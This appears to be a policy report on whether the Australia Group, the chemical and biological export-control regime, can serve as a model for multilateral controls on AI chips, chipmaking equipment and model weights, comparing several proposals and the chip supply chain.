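# The Australia Group as a model for multilateral export controls on AI chips and models

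## What is the Australia Group, and why is it raised in debates about AI?

The Australia Group is an informal group of 42 states and the European Union that works against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Its members agree on which chemicals, germs, toxins and equipment could help someone make such weapons. Each member then requires export licences for those items under its own law. The Group has met since 1985 under a permanent Australian chair. It has no founding treaty and no inspectors, and it cannot overrule a member.

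Some analysts, officials and AI developers now want a group like the Australia Group for advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines and trained models. Others think AI differs too much from nerve gas and anthrax for the comparison to hold.

### Licences, dual-use items and supplier clubs

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. The secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms, says officials may consider the destination country and the security situation around it, the sensitivity of the item, and the buyer's credentials and declared use. The Australia Group secretariat stresses that a licence requirement is not a ban. Members refuse an export only when they have a particular concern that someone may divert it to a weapons programme.

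Most of the difficulty lies with dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software or technology that can also have military uses. Farmers fumigate soil with chloropicrin, for example, but it is also a choking agent. In the chair's statement from its latest annual meeting, the Australia Group (2026) calls on all countries to strictly control chloropicrin exports and expresses grave concern at the chemical's alleged use against Ukraine. Officials review sales one by one, because banning the trade outright would hurt farmers and ignoring it might mean supplying a weapon.

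Export controls differ from sanctions, though governments increasingly blur the two. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) say that sanctions target a particular state or buyer to change its behaviour, while export controls traditionally apply to every destination and rest on shared security aims. Much of the argument about AI chips is over whether the present controls are export controls in this sense or sanctions.

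One country's export licensing rules achieve little if buyers can order the same goods from another country. Exporting states have therefore formed supplier clubs, informal groups that coordinate their national export controls without a treaty. The Australia Group is one of the four established clubs, which are known as export control regimes.

### Why the Group began

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. According to the Australia Group's *History*, the team also found that Iraq had obtained at least some of the precursors (the ingredients used to make the chemical agents) through legitimate trade. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025), a study for the EU's network of non-proliferation think tanks, traces the purchases to several Western states. Governments responded by requiring export licences, but each chose its own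 chemicals and rules, and buyers soon tried to exploit the gaps.

In April 1985, Australia proposed that the countries with export controls meet to align them. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June. They agreed on little except that it was worth exploring how to make the existing controls work better.

The detailed lists took longer. According to *Australia Group (AG)*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the group had a "warning list" of 50 dual-use chemicals in 1989, but only suggested that members control them. Members later agreed to control all 50, and in 1991 they added equipment and biological agents. New evidence of misuse sped up this work. In the late 1980s the press and governments learned that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and in the early 1990s evidence emerged that dual-use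 materials were reaching biological weapons programmes.

### How it works today

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) are a few pages long and written as a declaration by "The Government of xxx", where any government can fill in its name. A government that does so undertakes to apply the guidelines through its national legislation to transfers to any destination. It also undertakes to refuse a transfer if it judges that the item is meant for a chemical or biological weapon or that there is a significant risk of diversion. It should consider factors such as the buyer's record, the role of middlemen and the strength of export controls in the receiving country, but the decision remains "the sole and sovereign judgment of the Government".

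The guidelines cover both physical goods and intangible transfers, such as technical data sent by e-mail. They also call for a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or is told of a prohibited end use. If one member has refused a sale, the others promise to consult it before approving that sale themselves.

Five common control lists go with the guidelines:

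- chemical weapons precursors;
- dual-use chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment, with related technology and software;
- dual-use biological equipment, with related technology and software;
- human and animal pathogens and toxins;
- plant pathogens.

Each member must write a new entry into its own law before it has legal force there. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*, a US rule that took effect on 23 December 2024 added several items agreed at recent meetings, including instruments for the automated synthesis of peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins). The EU combines the lists of all four regimes into a single dual-use list. Many countries outside the Group copy either that list or the Group's, so in practice the Group sets a standard for far more than 42 states.

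Members meet at an annual plenary, usually in Paris, to make policy decisions by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Brockmann describes smaller meetings where most of the detailed work happens. Licensing and policy officials settle changes to the lists in an Implementation Meeting, usually without going back to the plenary. Technical experts follow new technologies. Customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers compare cases in an Enforcement Exchange, and a separate Information Exchange covers particular countries and trends in illicit buying. A state usually volunteers to host one more meeting between plenaries. Members also occasionally change a list between meetings by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline.

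Australia chairs the Group and its technical subgroups. It also runs the secretariat, which consists of a head and a small group of policy officers in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The United States maintains the handbook that explains the lists. This arrangement leaves much of the work to one country, but it has spared the Group the difficulty other regimes have had in finding a volunteer to chair and maintaining continuity when the chair changes.

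Nobody checks whether members keep their commitments. All members have joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, but the Group imposes no legal obligations, and NTI concludes that its effectiveness depends solely on the members' commitment and on how well their national measures work. New members need the consent of all existing ones, and only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined since 2007. A state can also declare that it will follow the Group's guidelines and lists without joining, as Kazakhstan did in 2015 and Albania and Montenegro did in 2025.

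### The other three regimes

The other multilateral export control regimes cover nuclear goods, missiles and conventional arms. Like the Australia Group, they are informal and work by consensus, but their members differ.

| Regime | Founded | What it covers | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | 48 states | Yes | Yes, since 2004 |
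| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons and related dual-use items | 42 states and the EU | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related items | 35 states | Yes, since 1995 | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and more than 1,000 dual-use items | 42 states | Yes, as a founder | No |

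The founding years come from SIPRI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page lists 1974 as the year its first members, including Russia, joined. The membership figures for the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) come from the regime itself, which describes itself as an informal political understanding.

The Australia Group is the only one of the four multilateral export control regimes that does not include Russia, which makes it easier for its members to raise concerns about Russia. In June 2026 they discussed concerns about chemical and biological weapons activity in Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chair made this public. In the 2000s, China applied to join the three regimes it does not belong to. The applications stalled because members doubted its proliferation record, and China then lost interest.

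Computer chips formally fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose dual-use list has categories for electronics and for computers. But Russia has blocked a number of additions there, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of the institute's 2026 yearbook, reports that a growing number of states and the EU have responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own. That probably explains much of the Australia Group's appeal in debates about AI, since it is the one working export control regime whose members broadly agree about whom they are worried about.

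### What an AI club would have to control

The Australia Group's experts discussed AI at the 2026 plenary as one of several emerging technologies with benefits and risks. The proposals for an AI club would instead copy the Group's form and apply it to the inputs to advanced AI, which cross borders as goods, as files and as a service.

AI chips and the machines that make them are physical goods, so customs officers can inspect shipments and exporters can apply for licences in the ordinary way. An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models, and a large data centre holds many thousands of them. Chipmaking equipment includes the tools that print circuits onto silicon, clean the wafers between steps and inspect the result. Some of these items are already on national and EU control lists. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech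 goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the European Commission added certain advanced computing chips in September, along with equipment for making and inspecting the masks that carry a chip's pattern. How the United States can bring its allies along on equipment controls remains an open question. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners if it wants to keep the critical machines from China.

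Model weights are the very large set of numbers, stored in files, that training adjusts until a model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Weights can be carried on a drive or sent over a network without a customs officer seeing them. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download. Later licence rules cannot undo that release. Existing regimes already control software and technology in intangible form, so they could in principle cover weights, but Brockmann names cloud storage and sharing as an area where states still apply the rules differently.

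The remaining route is remote access, the use of chips or models in another country over a network. A company can rent computing power in a foreign data centre and train its model there. Only data crosses the border, as the company sends instructions and files and receives results.

The US Commerce Department addressed this route in November 2026. It already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country on the US arms-embargo list, which includes China. Such a company could still rent the same chips elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of that gap. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power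 to such a company. A data centre that later starts supplying one also needs a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. The rule thus regulates a service by controlling the hardware that provides it, and leaves the exporter and the data centre to find out who the customer really is.

Developers can also offer a finished model as a service, keeping the weights and letting users send requests. This gives governments a different way to control access. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, and attributes this to the US government rather than to any technical or business reason. Nobody could cut off access in this way to a model whose weights are already on other people's machines.

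### What makes the model attractive, and what stands against it

The Australia Group's obvious attraction as a model is its informality. A government can take part without ratifying a new treaty, and it still makes the final decision on every export licence. The group also formed quickly, holding its first meeting about two months after Australia proposed it. Its control lists are public, so exporters know the rules and non-members can copy them. Members also trust one another enough to share confidential assessments of buyers and weapons programmes, which is hard to do in a forum that includes the states under suspicion.

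In its fortieth-anniversary statement, the Australia Group (2025) calls itself "agile and responsive". Brockmann is less sure. He says it has agreed changes to its lists more consistently than any other regime, but he also notes that it meets at most twice a year, that it has seen no major reform in a decade and that some observers had expected more from such like-minded members.

The Australia Group secretariat says that licensing works only if as many of the relevant supplier and transhipment countries as possible take part. This is a serious worry for AI because a chip's designer, factory, packaging plant and data centre may all be in different countries. The November rule has separate provisions for each of these four, and it adds a licence requirement for five further destinations (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) because of the risk that chips sent there will be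 re-exported.

Another difficulty is that a chip that counts as advanced this year may be ordinary in a few years, whereas a chemical that could be used to make nerve agent in 1985 still can be. Brockmann observes that list-based controls are hardest to write while the technical features that would define an item are still changing, and that many states then prefer to rely on outreach and catch-all controls.

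China is outside the Australia Group, but the Group's controls apply to every destination and concern weapons that international law forbids to everyone, whereas no comparable law forbids advanced AI. US chip controls since 2018 have been aimed at China in particular, and SIPRI describes their purpose as partly military and partly to keep the American lead in technology. An AI group built around those controls would not include its main target, which is also a major supplier. Since 2023 China has responded to US restrictions with export controls on critical minerals, which have disrupted supply chains in several of the countries such a group would need.

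## Who has proposed a supplier club for AI, and what would it do?

Since 2022, former officials, researchers and company heads have proposed several kinds of supplier club for AI. Two of the main designs cite the Australia Group as a precedent, but none copies it as a whole. Others start from the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some proposers want a club that keeps advanced technology from China, while others want one that keeps it from anyone who would develop AI dangerously.

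### Clubs of allies to supplement or replace Wassenaar

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have proposed the most developed plan for a club of allies. In 2022 they called for a fifth export control regime. Wolf, who headed export administration at the US Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, repeated the case to the US Senate's banking committee in 2023 in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*.

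Wolf and Weinstein object that the four existing regimes cover only items with a clear link to conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Governments now also worry about commercial technology that helps states abuse human rights, fragile supply chains, and China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts civilian companies' technology at the service of the armed forces. Russia also belongs to three of the regimes and can block changes there. Wolf and Weinstein would keep all four and add a regime of "techno-democracies", which could adopt the controls that Russia blocks and address these newer worries. AI chips would be only part of its remit. The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

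Members would agree on the items, uses and buyers to control, and each would apply the controls under its own law. Most allies would need new legislation first. Wolf notes that European governments had to put their 2022 export controls on Russia in their sanctions laws because they generally had no power to impose export controls outside the existing regimes. Members would also align their licensing policies, share enforcement intelligence and promise not to use the controls for protectionism. In return, they would trade more freely with one another, and most US controls on foreign-made goods would no longer apply to exports from member countries. Wolf and Weinstein do not specify which countries would found the regime or how they would make decisions.

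Much of the case for a supplier club is that unilateral controls quickly lose their effect. The United States has relied on foreign direct product rules, which apply US licensing to foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment. A foreign manufacturer can escape such a rule by replacing the American inputs, and each new control gives it another reason to do so. Wolf doubts that such a rule could work for AI software, data sets or algorithms, where the United States has no chokepoint.

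Matching controls by allies close off that option. Wolf's main example is Russia. More than 30 countries besides the United States began imposing similar controls on it in March 2022. He also cites a deal, nearly final when he testified, under which the Netherlands and Japan would restrict chipmaking equipment for China. The deal as written had gaps. For instance, Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help China's advanced chip factories, which Americans could not do.

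Wolf lists nine objections to a new regime and calls them valid but not insurmountable. For example, officials are already overstretched, and China might retaliate against members that depend on its market. The most serious objection is probably that countries have no incentive to join. Membership would add restrictions on their own companies, while countries that stay out can take the business that American companies give up. Relief from US controls would give countries some incentive to join, but only while those controls still reach foreign goods, and Wolf expects their reach to shrink.

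In *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposed a new coalition outside Wassenaar. The paper appeared shortly after the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. The coalition would include Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, which have large chip industries but do not belong to Wassenaar. Members would share information about their controls, notify one another of exports in advance, agree on common items to control, and cooperate on customs checks and on verifying buyers. The stated target is China's high-end chip sector.

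CSIS supports this with an example from the 1990s. When China launched Project 909 to make its own chips, Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive equipment before US regulators had finished discussing whether American companies could. The 2022 controls risked the same outcome. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $400 million because of them, and Asian and European competitors were ready to make the lost sales.

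André Brunel, a technology lawyer, proposed the tightest arrangement in a 2024 commentary for the defence news site C4ISRNET. He would turn part of Wassenaar into a binding treaty on advanced semiconductors among the United States, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty would name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as targets, and each member could veto another member's proposed exports. In the Australia Group, by contrast, each government makes the final decision on its own exports. Brunel's treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A more modest idea, "Wassenaar minus one", is that the existing members could continue without Russia.

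### Clubs that would supply only countries that regulate AI

Other proposals make a country's access to chips depend on how it governs AI. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, against minimum safety standards. To qualify, a country might have to license AI developers, their largest training runs and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products that incorporate AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI chips, models and other inputs to those countries.

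Trager and colleagues' main precedents are the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits each country's oversight of air safety, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. For export controls, they draw on the four regimes and cite three of the Australia Group's lists, which show that a club can control fairly generic goods, such as laboratory equipment and common chemicals. They would also borrow the regimes' exchange of information about licensing decisions and their no-undercut commitment, a promise to consult a member that has already refused a sale, which makes it harder for buyers to shop around.

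Trager and colleagues offer several options for running the organisation, including reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. The organisation would not necessarily need a treaty. They also suggest that a country should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments would then enforce the standards by default, and anyone who wanted to spare an offender would have to get the rules changed. They acknowledge that the departure of a few large markets could set off a cascade of others.

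A year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards. Members of the agreement would similarly refuse to supply large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of an international AI agency. Belfield lists the Australia Group and the other three regimes as further analogues.

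A supplier club for AI chips could work with only a handful of members, because the key companies in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. According to Belfield, each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The controls would apply to fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Buyers could not evade them for long by stockpiling, because each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive.

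Belfield would build the agreement in four phases on top of the existing US-led controls:

- Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from six large companies.
- Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks.
- Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location.
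- Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the AI agency.

Belfield expects the agreement to encourage smuggling and home-grown chipmaking, as current controls do. The agreement might also offend countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI (the most advanced models) when Belfield was writing. The plan depends on computing power remaining the main driver of AI progress. Belfield concedes that it would make much less sense if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for huge concentrations of chips.

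*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop any training run above a set size, anywhere in the world. Export controls are one part of it, and responsibility for them would be divided as it is under Wassenaar. An international council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would set the technical thresholds and maintain the control lists, while national agencies would issue or deny the licences. Governments would tell one another about denied licences and suspicious requests. Unlike Wassenaar or the Australia Group, the council would also classify buyers and limit how many chips each could have. Separate quotas would cap how many chips the world produces.

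### What AI company heads asked for at the G7

The heads of the leading American AI companies have made a much less specific proposal. On 17 June 2026 they joined G7 leaders for a closed-door lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France. People with knowledge of the talks told CNBC that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei reportedly wanted its members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, which generally means letting approved users work with a model while its developer keeps the weights. He also wanted a trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and joint work on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Anthropic declined to comment on the meeting,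 so the details remain unclear.

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks. The forum would not control exports. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that it would bring together democratic countries under US leadership, and that agreed standards would help them keep their access to frontier models. If Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports this accurately, countries that rejected the standards might lose access, which could give the forum a supplier club's main source of influence.

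The lunch produced no binding commitments. A month later, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating AI. All three favoured independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role. Governments have also held their own talks, including the US-led Pax Silica initiative on supply chains and G7 discussions about access for "trusted partners" (The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*).

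### The designs compared

| Proposal | Items | Members | Who decides | Main obligations | Main precedent | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Weinstein, 2022–23 | Strategic technologies, including advanced chips | Close allies with advanced technology | Members jointly; no voting rule given | New legal powers; aligned licensing; shared enforcement | Cold War committee on exports to the Soviet bloc | Mainly China and Russia |
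| CSIS, 2022 | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | US allies, plus Singapore, Israel and Taiwan | No rule given | Advance notice of exports; common items; joint enforcement | Wassenaar, as the system to replace | China's high-end chip sector |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | AI chips, models and products | Any certified country | A board; several options for its make-up | Safety regulation at home; limits on trade with uncertified countries | Aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies; Australia Group and other regimes for exports | Uncertified countries |
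| Brunel in C4ISRNET, 2024 | Advanced semiconductors | US, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | Each member can veto another's exports | Binding treaty limits on exports | Wassenaar, made binding | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea |
| Belfield, 2024 | The most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Chip-producing allies at first | Members, guided by an AI agency's findings | Chip tracking; safeguards at home; no large sales to non-compliant states | NPT | Countries outside the safeguards |
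| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | High-performance AI chips | Worldwide | An international council sets lists; states issue licences | Licensing, buyer quotas, notice of denied licences | Wassenaar for export controls | Risky buyers and anyone over quota |
| Amodei, 2026 | Frontier models, chips and critical components | US-led coalition | Not reported | Structured model access; chip trade without China | None reported | China |
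| Altman, 2026 | None directly; testing standards for models | Democracies under US leadership, according to Lehane | Not reported | Common testing standards | None reported | Possibly countries that reject the standards |

### A named rival or a dangerous use

The proposals differ on whether China could buy advanced chips if it adopted every AI safety rule a club could ask for. Brunel would still refuse to sell them, and CSIS and Amodei presumably would too. Wolf and Weinstein's regime would probably also block the sales, since much of its purpose is to respond to China's military and economic strategy. Belfield's agreement would in principle allow them. Trager and colleagues fall in between, because they expect certification to be necessary for an export but not always sufficient.

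The Australia Group is use-focused, at least in form. Its members refuse a sale because of what the buyer might do with the item.

The best argument for a rival-focused club is that this kind of judgement may be impossible for AI chips, because a hospital and an army can use the same chip. Wolf notes that dual-use licensing has always assumed that officials can regularly distinguish civil from military applications, and military-civil fusion undermines that assumption. If the Chinese army can draw on any Chinese company's technology, a licensing officer learns little from a company's clean record and can judge only by destination. Members of a rival-focused club also avoid a long argument about what counts as safe AI, because they only have to agree on which rivals they are worried about.

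Even that may be hard to get. Many allied officials dislike singling out countries, and Wassenaar's founding document says the arrangement will not be directed against any state. Members would have to give up sales in a very large market. China would have no way to earn back access and a strong incentive to smuggle chips and build its own. It is also unclear whether countries outside such a club would regard it as legitimate.

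Those who prefer a use-focused club worry about dangers that exist even without a rival. A carelessly trained model in a friendly country could still help someone design a pathogen, and Trager and colleagues point out that the pathogen could be released far from where it was designed. Controls on China alone would not address this risk. Conditional access gives every government a reason to regulate, and a government that loses access can regain it by improving its rules. Conditional access also discourages what Belfield calls "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers by leaving them unregulated, much as tax havens attract money.

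The hard part is writing the safety standard and checking whether countries meet it. The Australia Group could skip this step because treaties already ban the weapons it works against. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers have less in common on AI than on nuclear weapons, where all nuclear-armed states want to stop others from getting the bomb. Some governments might also use inspections to learn foreign AI companies' secrets.

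The two kinds of club may begin with much the same members. Belfield thinks an AI agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, and the Secure Chips Agreement would grow out of controls aimed at China. The agreement would differ from a rival-focused club by offering countries that start outside a credible way to join.

### A binding treaty, or no club at all

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that voluntary coordination like the Wassenaar Arrangement is useful only as a transition. The economic and political rewards for breaking a non-binding agreement on frontier AI are too great, they argue, and only binding rules with inspections will hold. Their models are the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention, inspectors visit declared sites, and a member that suspects cheating can request a surprise inspection. They concede that neither treaty works well against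 powerful or determined offenders. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003.

The argument for inspections is strongest when the agreement includes a rival, because neither side will rely on the other's word. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how the United States and China could check on each other. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in, but most of the more technical methods still needed years of research. A supplier club could make verification easier, because fewer governments would have to accept inspections if export controls kept advanced chips in fewer countries.

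A treaty and a supplier club can operate together, as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group already do. Belfield proposes a similar division for AI, in which an AI agency would check compliance and a chips agreement would control exports.

Scher and Thiergart concede that international cooperation may be unnecessary, though perhaps only in the short term, if the United States keeps its lead through strong chip controls and very strong security for model weights. It could then govern frontier AI through domestic regulation, without fear that someone elsewhere would develop equally advanced models.

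National controls are also fast. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide to comply with export controls that the US government imposed on 12 June. The government cited national security concerns over a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A group that needed the consent of dozens of governments would have struggled to act so quickly.

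But the allies had no say in a decision that cut off their own users. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" at the attempt to treat non-US users differently. One of the six is Japan, whose help the United States needs on chipmaking equipment.

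## Which countries would have to join?

Which countries would have to join depends on what the club controls. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands could together control the most important chipmaking machines. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could control most of the advanced chips. No small group could control access to computing power, because companies all over the world buy AI chips and can resell them or rent them out. Production is therefore concentrated enough for a supplier club, though critics who call the AI industry too diffuse for one are right about the buyers.

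### From design to data centre

Many companies are involved in making an AI chip and putting it to use. A design company lays out the circuits with specialised software and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry prints the circuits on silicon wafers. A packaging plant then joins each chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers and install them in data centres, where customers can use them over a network.

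| Stage | Leading companies | Main countries | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China | Nvidia is the largest seller |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | Three main suppliers |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML | Netherlands | One supplier |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | A few suppliers for each type of machine |
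| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, China | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% (third quarter of 2026) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | TSMC leads |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan, United States, with factories in many countries | Many suppliers |
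| Data centres and cloud access | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States, with sites worldwide | These five own 71% of AI computing power (end of 2025) |

The chip supply chain is most concentrated at lithography. Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that foundries use to print the finest layers of advanced chips.

The fabrication shares come from Counterpoint Research and cover foundry work on all chips, including simple ones, so TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher. Zeng (2026), of the research company IDC, expects TSMC to have only 44% of a broader market in 2026, which includes companies making chips of their own design. Scher and Thiergart put the number of factories needed for AI chips at fewer than 20 worldwide.

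TSMC has competitors at the leading edge. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had products on the market in the first quarter of 2026 that used a 2-nanometre process, the newest generation, while TSMC's first was not due until the third quarter. If either company wins AI orders, TSMC will matter less, but the club will not need another country, because Intel is American and Samsung is South Korean.

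The memory shares are also Counterpoint's, as reported by SamMobile (2026). TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) counts three major suppliers, so most of the remaining 17% presumably belongs to Micron, an American company. The number of major suppliers may grow. HBM is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows the Chinese company CXMT with 10% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier.

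Packaging is concentrated and scarce. Demand still exceeds supply, although Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its target for CoWoS, its method of mounting a chip and memory side by side, to 125,000 wafers a month.

The supply chain spreads out once the chips go into servers. Many companies assemble servers, many more resell them, and data centres can be built wherever there is enough land and electricity. But ownership of AI computing power is concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the five largest owners' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. All five are American, so the United States can regulate most of the world's AI computing power through its own companies.

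But the rest of the world's AI compute is still substantial. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, 2022 chips that researchers use as a unit of measurement. If the five companies have kept their share, everyone else owns the equivalent of nearly 6 million.

### Fewer makers than nuclear goods have

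Belfield contrasts nuclear goods, which have 6 to 59 makers each, with AI, which has one to three at many stages of production. The comparison comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote and which took its nuclear figures from a 2019 count. EUV machines, design software and HBM each have at most three main makers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has coordinated controls over goods with far more makers, so the number of makers is a poor reason to reject a club for AI.

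However, the comparison counts only manufacturers, not the companies that later resell the goods. It also favours AI by picking the stages with the fewest manufacturers. Once it has left the factory, an AI chip may be harder to control than nuclear material because it is not radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports cannot pick it up.

Belfield expects the concentration to last. The supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and several near-monopolies have kept high profit margins despite other companies' attempts to compete. China's effort to build its own chip industry is the most serious test of that forecast.

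Some of the narrow stages are more valuable for a club to control than others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring HBM production, chip fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as EUV machines. It recommends stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips. A shipment of chips gives a country a fixed amount of computing power, while a factory can produce chips for many years, even after the country has left the agreement. Refusing a sale of equipment would therefore have a larger effect than refusing a sale of chips, although the effect would take longer to appear.

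### Who would pass the Australia Group's test

To join the Australia Group, a country must manufacture, export or transship (pass on to another country) items on the group's control lists. It must also have an effective licensing system, be willing to punish violations, and be able to exchange confidential information. Brockmann thinks the first requirement is meant to admit states that would have to apply export controls in practice and exclude those that only receive the goods.

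In an AI version of the Australia Group, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and China would all qualify as manufacturers. Excluding China would require a further condition, and AI has no treaties like those that Australia Group members must join.

Singapore and Malaysia could qualify as exporters or transshippers if the other members trusted their controls. US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips, so some members might want evidence of enforcement first.

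The test works less well for a country that imports chips and keeps them. Such a country might never export a listed item, yet its data centres could train models for customers anywhere. Brockmann notes that the word "exporter" already covers countries that send out sensitive technology in intangible form. Renting out a chip is different, because the customer receives the results of a calculation and not the technology. An AI club would have to add a fourth category to the Australia Group's three, for countries that host computing services.

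### The smallest useful membership

A club for chipmaking equipment would need the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Netherlands alone could block sales of EUV machines, but a chip factory also needs machines to deposit materials on the wafer, etch them away and inspect the result. American and Japanese companies make most of the best of these machines and often compete with each other, so either country could fill orders that the other refused. Germany would be a natural fourth member, since the Dutch company ASML depends on German companies for the mirrors and lasers in its EUV machines.

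A club for AI chips would need the United States for design, Taiwan for fabrication and packaging, and South Korea for memory. It could operate for a while without Japan and the Netherlands, but a lasting club would need both to stop selling chipmaking equipment to anyone who wanted to build a rival chip industry. Belfield names the same five countries.

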